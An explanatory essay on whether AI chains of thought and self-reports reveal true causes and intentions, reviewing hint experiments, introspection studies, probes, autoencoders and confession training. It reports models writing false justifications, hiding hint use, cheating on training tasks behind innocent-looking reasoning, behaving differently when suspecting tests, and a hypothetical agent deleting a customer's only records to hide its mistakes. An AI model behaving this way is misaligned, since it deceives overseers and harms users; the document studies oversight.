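*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which 52 shoppers chose among four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Shoppers praised the quality of the pair they chose. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the interviewer suggested it. In another experiment, people memorised pairs of words before answering questions. Learning "ocean–moon", for example, made them more likely to name Tide as a detergent. Across several such pairs, the share who gave the related answer rose from 10 to 20 per cent. People explained that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it, and hardly ever mentioned the words they had memorised.

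Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices much as an onlooker would, by asking what usually leads people to make such a choice. Ericsson and Simon replied in 1980 that people can accurately report what they are attending to while they think aloud, and go wrong mainly when asked afterwards why they did something. Newell and Shanks argued in 2014 that the position of the stockings may have influenced shoppers by making the last pair they examined seem better. If so, a shopper who said "they felt softer" accurately reported her immediate reason but didn't know what had caused it.

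In 2005, Johansson, Hall and colleagues reported a failure they called choice blindness. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only about 13 per cent of the swaps at the time, or about a quarter if we include people who later said they had suspected something. Many who missed a swap explained a choice they had not made, sometimes citing details found only in the rejected photograph, such as earrings.

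Some of these people may just have been describing the photograph in their hand. How the experimenter asks also matters a great deal. When Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2013, an interviewer first helped participants describe in detail how they had made some of their choices. With that help, they noticed 80 per cent of the swaps.

### Reporting a decision and reporting its cause

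A shopper who says "I chose the pair on the right" is correctly reporting her decision. If she adds "because they were softer", she is reporting what caused the decision, and she may be wrong. The stocking experiment casts doubt only on reports of causes. In the choice-blindness experiment, people lost track of the decision itself, but the decision was trivial and a stranger was actively deceiving them.

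An AI agent's decisions are often easier to verify than a person's, because the transcript contains its commands. But some decisions do not appear in any command. Suppose the agent in the archive case writes, "This is the largest file, so I will delete it." A delete command would confirm that the agent decided to delete the archive, but not that it chose the archive for its size. To test that, the company can rerun the agent on a disk where the archive is one of the smallest files. If the agent still picks the archive, size probably wasn't the reason for its choice.

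### The planted-hint design

Most experiments on language models use multiple-choice questions, because it is easy to see when an answer has changed. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, set out the usual procedure:

1. The researchers ask the model a question and record its answer, say B.
2. They pick one of the other options at random, say D, and ask the question again with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is D."
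3. They keep only the cases in which the model switches to D.
4. They check whether the model's chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The hint is the only difference between the two runs, so it very probably changed the answer. A model could also switch answers by chance, but researchers can prevent this by having the software always pick the most probable next word. They also use less conspicuous hints, such as putting the answer in metadata or marking it with a black square.

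*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives four conditions for a faithful explanation. Its steps must matter to the answer, the answer must depend on them, the explanation must disclose every critical cause, and the reasoning must meet appropriate standards, such as those of logic. A chain of thought that omits the hint fails the third condition but might still meet the others.

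### Hints that models used and did not mention

Turpin and colleagues carried out the first well-known experiment of this kind in 2023, on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, they reordered the options in a set of example questions so that the right answer was always in the same position. The models often picked the option in that position for the next question and argued for it in detail even when it was wrong. According to Barez and colleagues, accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent on a suite of tasks, and the explanations never mentioned the ordering. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, describes this as a test of a simple picture in which the question influences the answer only through the written reasoning. If so, it would be surprising for a feature that the reasoning ignores to change the answer.

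Both models are now very old and predate "reasoning models", which developers train to write long chains of thought. In April 2025 Anthropic tested two reasoning models. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Anthropic's researchers also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026), the models often wrote false justifications for these answers without mentioning that they had used the hints.

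A false justification is worse than an omission because it gives the reader a wrong explanation. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a calculation in which a cosine came to 0.8, which led to 4. The researchers traced which internal features contributed to which and found that the model had worked backwards from the hint to find a value that would produce it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites earlier work in which some models went further and wrote that they saw no hints in the question while using one, much as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers denied the effect of position.

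Models can also misdescribe their methods even when nobody has planted anything. Researchers at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When they asked how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes the general problem: a model learns to produce text alongside a process, and people mistake that text for a report on the process.

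### Does omitting a hint make an explanation unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava first reproduced the usual result with three small models and three kinds of hint. In every setting, at least 80 per cent of the chains of thought that had followed a hint did not mention it. But they think this figure mostly measures how incomplete the explanations are. A model's computation is spread across many components working at once, so a few sentences cannot describe all of it. An explanation that leaves out one cause may still describe the others correctly.

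The researchers ran several other tests on the chains of thought that had not mentioned the hint. In one, they replaced the whole chain with three dots. This changed the answer in more than 20 per cent of cases in many settings, and in up to 72 per cent for one of the larger models they tested later, so the text had affected the answer in those cases. In another test, they made the model unlearn single steps of its reasoning. For one small model, at least half of the chains they could test this way contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned.

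They also separated two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. A hint can act directly, or it can change what the model writes, and the writing can then change the answer. Let p(question, reasoning) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer when it receives that question and that reasoning:

direct effect = p(hinted question, original reasoning) − p(original question, original reasoning)

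indirect effect = p(original question, hinted reasoning) − p(original question, original reasoning)

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the model gives D a probability of 10 per cent without a hint. If the researchers add the hint but keep the original reasoning, the probability rises to 30 per cent, so the direct effect is 20 percentage points. If they remove the hint and paste in the reasoning the model wrote when it could see the hint, the probability rises to 45 per cent, so the indirect effect is 35 points. With the professor's hint, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning never named the hint. The results for larger models were less uniform. When the hint was in the metadata, Qwen-3-32B's reasoning made the hinted answer less likely.

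This is good evidence that the written reasoning often affects the answer, rather than being added after the model has settled on one. It is weaker evidence that the reasoning is a good explanation of the answer. If a professor's opinion leads a model to write a one-sided argument for D, and that argument leads it to answer D, the reasoning did affect the answer. But a reader will think the argument persuaded the model on its merits, and will not learn about the professor's influence.

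Zaman and Srivastava's other main argument is that models are more likely to mention a hint at least once if they get more attempts. With the professor's hint, one small model had a probability close to 0.9 of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. If the chance were the same for every question, a 13 per cent chance on each attempt would be enough to produce that figure. The other two small models stayed below 0.5, and extra attempts hardly helped any of the three when the hint was in the metadata or marked with black squares. A company investigating its agent therefore has a reason to rerun the agent many times and read every explanation, but not to trust the single explanation that the agent wrote before it deleted the file.

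The program they used to detect mentions of the hint was also poor. When they read the chains of thought themselves, they found that only 36 per cent of those the program flagged mentioned the hint, and that it had flagged only 31 per cent of all the chains that did. They repeated the first two tests on chains that didn't even contain the hint's words, and their conclusions held up. Barez and colleagues accept that counting mentions can overstate unfaithfulness, but reply that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is dangerous.

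### Different judges, different scores

The method used to decide whether a chain of thought acknowledges a hint substantially affects the results. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) collected 10,276 cases in which hints had changed the answers of 12 models, and scored them in three ways. A program that searched for phrases such as "the professor suggested" counted 74.4 per cent as faithful. When a panel of three language models also examined the cases that the program had missed, the figure rose to 82.6 per cent. Young also asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer, and it accepted 69.7 per cent.

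The disagreement was greatest for hints that appeal to a model's tendency to defer to people. The program and panel counted 97.3 per cent of these cases as faithful, while Claude Sonnet 4 counted 53.9 per cent. The program and panel counted 883 cases as faithful that Claude did not, and Claude counted two that they did not. This is probably because a model can mention a hint without acknowledging that it affected the answer. For example, it might write "the professor says D, but let me work this out" and then produce an argument for D. The choice of judge also changed the models' faithfulness rankings, with Qwen3.5-27B first on one measure and seventh on another.

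DeepSeek R1 scored 94.8 per cent when judged by the program and panel and 74.8 per cent when judged by Claude, whereas Anthropic had reported 39 per cent. Young cautions that Anthropic used different prompts and a different version of the model, so the difference in judges cannot account for the whole gap. None of these figures can be treated as the definitive rate at which a model reports its reasons.

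Claude's stricter standard is more useful for judging an agent's conduct. The company needs to know whether the agent deleted the archive because of the log of its mistakes, and a mention of the log somewhere in the agent's reasoning doesn't help much with that.

### Tasks that require written reasoning

A model can follow a hint that says "the answer is D" without writing anything down. But if the hint gives the answer as the result of a long calculation, and the model cannot do the calculation without writing out the steps, it has to show that it is using the hint. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) makes an argument of this kind. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, suggests treating a chain of thought more as a scratchpad that helps a model remember and plan than as a story about its reasoning. On this view, people can learn a lot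 from how a model uses the scratchpad, even if it doesn't write down everything that influences it. METR's experiments suggested that chains of thought might contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice.

Barez and colleagues accept that on hard tasks the written steps may be part of the computation. They cite work in which chains of thought revealed that models were cheating on their training tasks. But the same work found that models rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning learned to write it and kept cheating.

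Models sometimes make an error in a written step and then continue as if they had written the correct result. For example, a model might calculate the longest side of a triangle as 16 when it should be 13, and then use 13 without comment. In some experiments, meaningless filler such as a row of dots improved models' answers, so some of the benefit of writing out reasoning may come from the extra computation and not from what the words mean. Written reasoning is more likely to affect a model's answer when the task is difficult, but researchers still have to test whether it does.

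In the archive case, a model that spent several hours tracking down every copy of the log, while keeping up a plausible cover story, would find it much harder to avoid writing down some of its plan than a model that deleted one file. So an entirely innocent chain of thought is better evidence of innocence when it accompanies a long and elaborate series of actions than when it accompanies a single command, provided that training has not taught the model to keep such plans out of its text.

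### Measurements on newer models

The newest detailed measurements are of open-weight models. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies…*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 of them, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. They asked questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and gave the model information about the user's leanings. The information was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the user's views. It appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result.

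They looked for something more specific than a mention of the user's views. A chain of thought counted only if it recorded a decision to tailor the answer to them. They then calculated how often the model tailored its answer without recording that decision:

unrecorded tailoring = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those that record the decision)

For example, if half of the answers follow the preference and 60 per cent of those do not record the decision, the rate is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. For all 15 models, the rate was 0.03 to 0.21 higher when the information came from a tool, although the wording was identical. Models were also less likely to record the decision when they had to infer the preference from raw material.

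Some answers may have matched the user's view by coincidence, since each question had only two sides. In those cases, there was no decision to tailor the answer, and so none to record. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by counting a case only if the model took no firm position on the same question when it knew nothing about the user. They also repeated the scoring with a second judge, which gave different absolute figures but the same main findings.

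These results are a problem for anyone investigating an agent, because agents get most of their information from tools. The archive agent, for example, would get the file listing, the "sole copy" note and the log from tools. Telling the models to name the source of each piece of information and explain how it had shaped the answer didn't reliably help. The gap between tools and users shrank for seven models and grew for four. For four of the seven, it shrank mainly because unrecorded tailoring to users' messages became more common.

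Much less is public about the leading commercial models. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, and Anthropic and OpenAI use different methods for those they report. One recent result suggests that seeing a model's reasoning can make a monitor worse at detecting violations. Exame reports that the UK's AI Security Institute ran a simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations by GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19 per cent when it saw only the actions and 51 per cent when it also saw the full chain of thought. Plausible excuses in the reasoning may have misled the monitor, but OpenAI's documentation doesn't explain the higher miss rate or give the number of records compared. In Gema and colleagues' tests, adding the reasoning helped one monitor slightly when the information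 came from the user and made no detectable difference when it came from a tool.

Models may also explain themselves differently when they treat a task as a test. OpenAI found in November 2026 that six models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57 to 83.7 per cent of attempts at one test, depending on the model, but in 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the real coding sessions it examined. Gema and colleagues excluded cases where a model wrote of such a suspicion from their main results. Few earlier studies of hints are likely to have done this.

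### What a missing cause says about an intention

A hint can cause a model's answer without being the model's aim. A model that follows the professor may be trying to get the right answer and treating the professor's opinion as evidence. If it then writes "I was trying to answer correctly", that is true, even though it leaves out what changed its answer. Likewise, the archive agent might have picked that file because it was listed first. Its explanation could leave that out and still be right that it was only trying to free space.

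The experiments that rewarded wrong answers bear more directly on aims, but training may have given those models either the aim of scoring points or only a habit of copying hints. Their justifications are false about the cause either way, but they conceal an aim only if the models had that aim. Researchers could look for the difference with the kind of test Ward and colleagues proposed, by guaranteeing the model full marks whatever it answers and checking whether it still follows the hint.

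Sometimes an action's cause is tied to its aim. If the agent deleted the archive to hide the log, the log influenced what it did, whether or not its chain of thought said so. Suppose the company thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the log played a part, and finds no mention of it. If an agent with this motive would have mentioned the log 39 per cent of the time, as in Anthropic's figure for DeepSeek R1, the company should become only about 62 per cent confident that the log was irrelevant. At Young's figures for the same model, its confidence should rise to about 80 or 95 per cent. All three confidence levels may be too high, since an agent that wants to hide its mistakes has a reason not to write about them, and a model answering an exam question usually has no such reason.

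Planted hints are least useful for finding out what an agent foresaw, because the experiments count only cases in which the hint changed the answer. An agent that read the "sole copy" note, expected the customer to lose the records and deleted the archive anyway would have deleted it without the note too. Because the expectation did not affect the deletion, these experiments cannot show how often an agent would leave such an expectation out of its account. Researchers would have to establish what the model expected in some other way and then see whether it reports it. Experimenters attempt something similar when they inject a concept into a model's internal states and ask whether it notices.

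## Experiments on whether models can detect and report their own states

To test whether a model reports its own states accurately, researchers need to know the right answer before they ask. They can ask about matters that anyone can check, or put a state into the model themselves.

### Training and checking self-reports

Perez and Long proposed that developers first train a model to answer questions about itself that can be checked, such as how often it gets a certain kind of problem right or which part of the input most influenced its answer. Developers would leave some categories of question out of the training. If the model also did well on those, there would be some reason to trust its answers to questions nobody can check. Developers would also train a second model only on questions that require no self-knowledge. If both models then described themselves in the same way, training the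 first model on questions about itself had probably added no introspective evidence.

Perez and Long suggested four checks on the resulting reports:

1. The model should answer consistently when the wording changes, including when leading questions push it in opposite directions.
2. Variants of the model that differ only in some trivial respect, such as the order of their training examples, should give similar reports.
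3. The model should hold to its report when it reads evidence against it, as someone who has stubbed her toe goes on believing that she is in pain.
4. Researchers should be able to find an internal state that plausibly corresponds to the reported one and helps to cause the report.

These checks were designed for reports of pain, desire and consciousness, and they do not all work equally well for intentions. Consistency is just as useful. Agreement between variants is less useful, because two variants could form different plans for the same disk and both describe them accurately. Resilience may even mislead. An agent that deleted the archive to hide its mistakes has a reason to stick to its story, while an honest agent that finds the "sole copy" note in its transcript ought to reconsider whether it had noticed the risk. Corroboration from inside the model is the most promising check, because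 an expectation at the moment of deletion would be a state at a particular point in the transcript, and the company can run the model on that transcript again.

Intentions also have an advantage over pain because people can test for them by changing the situation. Developers could establish what an agent was aiming at in many simple tasks and use those answers for training.

This kind of training might create the state it is supposed to reveal. Perez and Long point out that if developers reward a model for being truthful and also for saying that it has a certain preference, only a model that has the preference can do both. That is a problem for anyone who wants to know what the original model was like. But the company might welcome this effect if rewarding its agent for truthfully saying "I intend to look for a second copy" produced an agent that looked for one.

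### Injecting a concept

As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) altered these numbers directly. To find a pattern that represents bread, for example, Lindsey recorded a model's activations after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for similar requests about other things. Lindsey then added this pattern to the activations during a different conversation, a technique called concept injection. Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject a thought, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. Since the text was the same with and without the injection, the model could not get the answer from the text.

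Lindsey counts a model's description of its own state as introspective if it meets four criteria:

1. The description is accurate.
2. It depends on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a language model only because training taught it to is accurate but fails this test.
3. The dependence does not run through the model's own output. A model that infers from its strange replies that someone has tampered with it is doing what any reader could do.
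4. The model registers that it is in the state before it says so. If researchers stimulate a model to say "love", it might complete the stock phrase "I am thinking about" with that word without having recognised anything.

Lindsey had only indirect evidence for the fourth. A trial counted as a success only if the model first reported detecting something and then named the concept.

Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 did best. At the most effective injection layer and strength, Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials, and it never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. The injections did not make it say "yes" more often to unrelated questions. But it usually missed weak injections, and strong ones could make it ramble about the concept. In one trial with the concept "ocean", a model denied noticing anything and added that the ocean remained calm. When the prompt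 did not explain the experiment and only asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injection. Even in the successful trials, the model may have invented much of its description of how the thought felt. Opus 4.1 is no longer a recent model, so newer models could well succeed more often.

A low success rate with no false alarms makes a positive report much more informative than silence. Suppose the archive agent reports noticing the "sole copy" note in 20 per cent of the cases where it did notice, and never when it did not. If it reports noticing, the company should believe it. If it reports nothing, a company that was 50 per cent confident that the agent had not noticed should become only about 56 per cent confident (100 divided by 180). The real figure would probably be lower still, because the models in the experiment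 had nothing to gain by denying an injected thought, whereas the agent might gain by denying that it noticed the note.

### Whether the model meant to say it

Another of Lindsey's experiments concerns a very simple kind of intention. The model had to read a sentence and say what word came to mind, but Lindsey filled in its answer with a random word, such as "bread". Lindsey then asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. The model usually called it an accident, but it could have worked this out by rereading the conversation, since the word had nothing to do with the sentence.

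To test whether the model was doing more than rereading, Lindsey injected the bread pattern into its activations for the original sentence without changing the text. Opus 4.1 then denied less often that it had meant to say the word. Injecting the pattern after the word had appeared did not have this effect. So the model seems to judge whether it meant to say something partly by what it was representing beforehand.

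This experiment helps answer the question raised by Anscombe's shopper, whether a model could recognise a forged item on its own list. Apparently it sometimes can, and not only because the item looks out of place. But the recognition easily goes wrong. After the injection, the model claimed a word it had not chosen and made up a reason why it had come to mind. Having a concept active at the right moment was enough to make it claim an intention. Being about to say "bread" is also much simpler than planning to hide a log over several hours, so a model that can check whether it intended a word may not be able to check whether it had such a plan.

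### From detecting a change to reporting it

Some critics think that a model could pass the injection test just by detecting that something is abnormal, and others have found that injections work partly by making the model more likely to answer "yes". *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a task designed with these objections in mind. The researchers show the model ten labelled words and inject a concept at one of them or at none. The model has to answer with the label of the word where the injection happened, or "none" if there was no injection. They score only the first thing it outputs, so it cannot draw on anything it has already written.

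Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10 per cent of the time. The three models, all fairly small, named the right position in 44, 54 and 66 per cent of trials on average, and correctly answered "none" in 63 to 89 per cent of trials without an injection. These figures are somewhat inflated because Zou and colleagues used the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials. The results also depended on how the words were labelled. One LLaMA model located 72 per cent of injections when the words were labelled with digits in order, but 36 per cent when the digits were shuffled. With shuffled digits, it correctly answered "none" in only 13 per cent of trials without an injection.

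The researchers then looked for the parts of each model that produced the answer, concentrating on attention heads, which carry information from one place in the text to another. A group of 32 heads in the middle layers, which they call gate heads, affects whether the model reports a position. One or two router heads in a later layer help select the position it names. When the researchers gave the gate heads the outputs they would have had without an injection, the model answered "none" more often, even if the router heads were still supplying the location. A model can therefore contain the information for a correct report and still answer that nothing happened. If the archive agent writes that it noticed no risk, this could be false without any attempt to deceive.

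The wording of the question can have a similar effect. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into a 32-billion-parameter model while it processed the first part of a conversation, then removed them before asking about them. The model gave "yes" a probability of 0.3 per cent when there had been an injection and 0.2 per cent when there had not. When the researchers added a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, the probabilities rose to 39.9 and 0.8 per cent. Signs of detection appeared in the later layers but faded in the last few, before they could affect the output.

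Some of this increase may reflect uncertainty instead of detection, since injections also shifted the model's answers to confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids. The same document that helped this model lowered the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 75 to 38 per cent. An investigator who wants to question an agent would therefore benefit from first planting some states in it and finding out which wording gets accurate answers, before asking about the deletion.

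### Reporting learned preferences

An injected concept is brief and artificial. Preferences that a model acquires through training are more like an agent's ordinary aims, because they last and guide its choices. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models could report such preferences. They made up 100 characters, each choosing between options of one kind, such as Macbeth, who was shopping for a condo. For each character, they drew five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute of the options, such as floor area or ceiling height. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per character and never showed them the weights.

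The researchers used new choices by the models to estimate the weights they had learned. In separate conversations that contained no choices, they asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The reported and learned weights had a correlation of 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 is no linear relationship. General knowledge of what people like could not explain this, because the same models' answers before the training barely correlated with the learned weights (0.10 and −0.01).

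Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to report the correct weights for half of the characters. For the other half, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also improved the models' reports of preferences they already had. Perez and Long had hoped for roughly this result, although Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models were introspecting.

The result is relevant to the archive case because the deletion alone did not show whether the agent cared a lot about the customer's loss and thought it unlikely, or hardly cared and thought it quite likely. If agents can report how heavily they weigh such things, their answers could help show which was true. But a correlation of 0.54 accounts for only about 29 per cent of the variation in the weights, so the reports could still be quite inaccurate. The models also had no particular reason to misreport their weights,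 since nobody would blame them for Macbeth's preferences in condos.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the experiment with open models and found that accurate reporting developed much later than the preferences. Early in training, a 32-billion-parameter model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. Later, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report anything. Two smaller models ended up with reports that tended to be the opposite of their choices, which the researchers cannot explain. This result shows that a model can learn to act on a preference without being able to give even a roughly correct account of it.

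They now had two versions of one model that chose well, but only one could describe how it chose. They trained small additions to both versions on new characters, which gave them 32 matched pairs, and estimated how much each part of an addition contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two tasks relied on more similar parts in the accurate reporters. Average similarity was 0.34 in that group and 0.08 in the inaccurate one, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern of contributions. Reporting relied most on layer 38 in both groups. Choosing also relied most on layer 38 in the accurate group, but on layer 49 in the inaccurate one. Switching on the parts that mattered most for one task also reproduced the model's behaviour on the other, and this took 8 to 12 times fewer parts in the accurate group.

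This is the most direct evidence so far on how accurate and inaccurate reports differ inside a model, and the method doesn't require anyone to read the report. But it cannot yet establish whether an individual agent's report is accurate. The scores of accurate and inaccurate reporters overlapped, and Atkinson and colleagues say that a high score is good evidence of accuracy but a low score is not strong evidence against it. Some accurate reporters with low scores may have reached the right answer through a process that had little to do with how they made their choices. The preferences were also very simple, consisting of five numbers that the researchers knew in advance, and an agent's reasons for deleting a file may not take that form.

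### Whether the model knows more than an outsider

Plunkett and colleagues built partly on *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), which trained models to predict their own answers to hypothetical questions. These models predicted their own answers better than other models trained on the same facts about them, and the paper concluded that the self-predicting models had privileged access to information about themselves.

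In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) tested 21 open models on their knowledge of language, which can be measured directly from the probabilities a model assigns to sentences. They asked the models about this knowledge and checked whether a model's answers predicted its own probabilities better than another model's. According to Atkinson and colleagues, similarity between models largely explained any advantage. Similar models predict one another well, and a model is more similar to itself than to any other model, so an advantage in predicting itself need not come from introspection.

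*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song et al., 2025) argues that introspection requires more than a causal link between a state and a report. One disputed case is a model that writes a sentence and then estimates its own "temperature", a setting that controls how random its choice of words is. The temperature affects the estimate, but anyone who reads the sentence could make the same estimate. By the paper's standard, the estimate would count as introspection only if the model had better access to the setting than an outsider has.

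This standard suits an investigation well because the company can already read the archive agent's transcript. The objection is strongest against experiments in which models predict their own answers. It is weaker against concept injection, where the text contains no clue to the injected concept, and against the preference experiments, where the models could not see their choices when they reported the weights.

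### Asking changes the state

A model that can access its own states may still not report the one the investigator wants to know about. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) asked eight open models to rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were on a scale from 0 to 9. They also trained probes, which are simple formulas that estimate these states from a model's activations. To test the probes, they pushed activations along the corresponding directions and had another model judge whether the replies changed as expected, for example by becoming happier. The replies generally did change as expected.

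The ratings were only weakly related to the probe's reading of the model's last reply, taken before the question. Even in the cases where the two were clearly related, the earlier state explained only 2 per cent of the variation in the ratings on average. The state at the start of the answer, after the model had processed the question, explained 13.6 per cent in the corresponding cases. Asking the question shifted the probe's reading by about three standard deviations, and a question about the length of the last reply shifted it just as much.

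The ratings weren't very specific either. A feeling's rating was most closely related to the probe for that feeling in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and feeling. In one model, the happiness rating followed the probe for interest far more closely than the probe for happiness. Larger models did no better, although the largest had only 27 billion parameters and none was a leading commercial model.

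If this also holds for intentions, an agent that explains its deletion may mostly be reporting a state that the company's question produced. The earlier state remains available, because later text does not alter the activations a model computed for earlier text, and the "bread" experiment suggests that some models can use them. But a model may not use them when someone asks it for a number or a reason. Martorell and Bianchi studied moods, which have no clear object. The archive agent's expectation that the customer would lose the records does have one, so it might be easier to recover. Researchers could test this with Martorell and Bianchi's method by training a probe for that expectation and comparing the agent's later report with the probe's reading at the moment of deletion.

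### Putting activations into words

The company could also try to read the earlier state without asking the agent, using Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into English. Anthropic has since used them to examine Claude's beliefs. Šekrst and Geld explain that the method uses two modified copies of the model. One copy, the verbalizer, describes the activations at one layer in a few short fragments. The other, the reconstructor, tries to reproduce the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the verbalizer when the reconstruction is close to the original. For three Claude models, the reconstructions captured about 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations.

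Šekrst and Geld object that this reward does not make the descriptions true. To reproduce a state, the reconstructor needs only enough information to identify it. Suppose a description reads "active on words like 'sorry' and 'unfortunately'; the model is deciding to soften bad news". The first part may be enough to identify the state. If the second part were replaced with "the model is estimating the reader's social class", the verbalizer would lose reward only to the extent that the change made the reconstruction less accurate.

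They contrast this with an experiment in which researchers asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. An internal feature that seemed to represent Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the researchers had misidentified the feature, the experiment would probably have failed. An autoencoder's training includes no such test for wrong descriptions.

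Anthropic's own measurements give the objection some support. Removing a true claim about the input text from a description damaged the reconstruction most, removing a false but related claim damaged it less, and removing an unrelated false claim damaged it least. Šekrst and Geld point out that one would expect this if the reconstructor rewarded closeness and not truth. The rate of invented details also stayed flat during training. Anthropic's researchers advise looking for recurring themes instead of relying on single claims, and confirming findings by other methods.

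Such confirmation is sometimes possible. In one case, the descriptions indicated that Claude was planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The researchers changed the word to "mouse" in the description and steered the model using the difference between the reconstructions from the two descriptions. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. But such a test can confirm that a state affects the output without confirming what kind of state it is. For example, the verbalizer might describe a state as a belief that someone is testing the model when the state only registers that the prompt looks artificial.

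Suppose the verbalizer describes the archive agent's state just before the deletion as "only copy of customer's records; accepts the loss". If many descriptions mentioned the only copy, that would be useful evidence that the agent represented the file that way, which is much of what the company needs to judge whether it foresaw the loss. "Accepts the loss" is less reliable because it describes the agent's attitude, and the verbalizer might have received nearly the same reward for a false description of that attitude. The company could weaken the "only copy" pattern and run the agent again. If the agent then deleted the file more readily, the pattern had been holding it back. If nothing changed, the agent might have known about the risk and not cared, or it might have represented the words without connecting them to a risk.

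### Training models to confess

Developers can also train a model to volunteer what an investigator would want to know. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a proof of concept that trains models to report when they break their instructions or take unintended shortcuts. Manas Joglekar, Jeremy Chen, Gabriel Wu and colleagues used the method on GPT-5 Thinking, according to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*. eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest* (2025) notes that it judges more than a model's main answer.

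A confession of this kind is mainly about conduct. Developers can check "I deleted the file without looking for a second copy" against the commands in the transcript, and if they set up a temptation on purpose, they will know whether the model gave in to it. They can therefore tell which confessions to reward. "I deleted the file because it held a log of my mistakes" is much harder to score because it gives a motive. Unless developers have established the motive separately, perhaps by changing the situation as Ward and colleagues suggest, they can only reward confessions that sound honest.

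The value of a confession as evidence depends on how often the model fails to confess after breaking a rule and how often it confesses when it has not broken one. In a made-up example, an agent breaks a rule in 20 of every 100 runs, confesses to 90 per cent of these violations, and wrongly confesses in 5 per cent of the other runs. About 82 per cent of its confessions are then correct (18 out of 22), and it broke a rule in about 2.6 per cent of the runs without a confession (2 out of 78). If the rate of wrong confessions rose to 30 per cent, fewer than half of its confessions would be correct. Developers could easily cause such a rise by rewarding every confession, accurate or not.

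These rates would also have to come from cases like the one under investigation. A model that reliably admits to breaking a formatting rule may be less reliable about a deletion it has tried to conceal.

### When verdicts feed back into training

All these experiments measure reports at one point in a model's development. If people begin to judge agents by their reports, and developers use those judgements in training, the reports may change.

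Suppose the company's agents sometimes delete files they should have kept. Some then write "I meant only to free space", and others write "I noticed that it might be the only copy". Reviewers treat the first as an accident and the second as recklessness, and developers train the next version to get better verdicts. Training could achieve this by making the agent more careful, or by making it write "I meant only to free space" more often, which may be a much smaller change. This can happen without the agent planning to deceive its reviewers, because training strengthens whatever happened to precede a good score.

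The excuse then loses its value as evidence, because agents that foresaw the loss become almost as likely to offer it as agents that did not. Reviewers who keep treating it the same way will excuse more and more agents that foresaw the loss.

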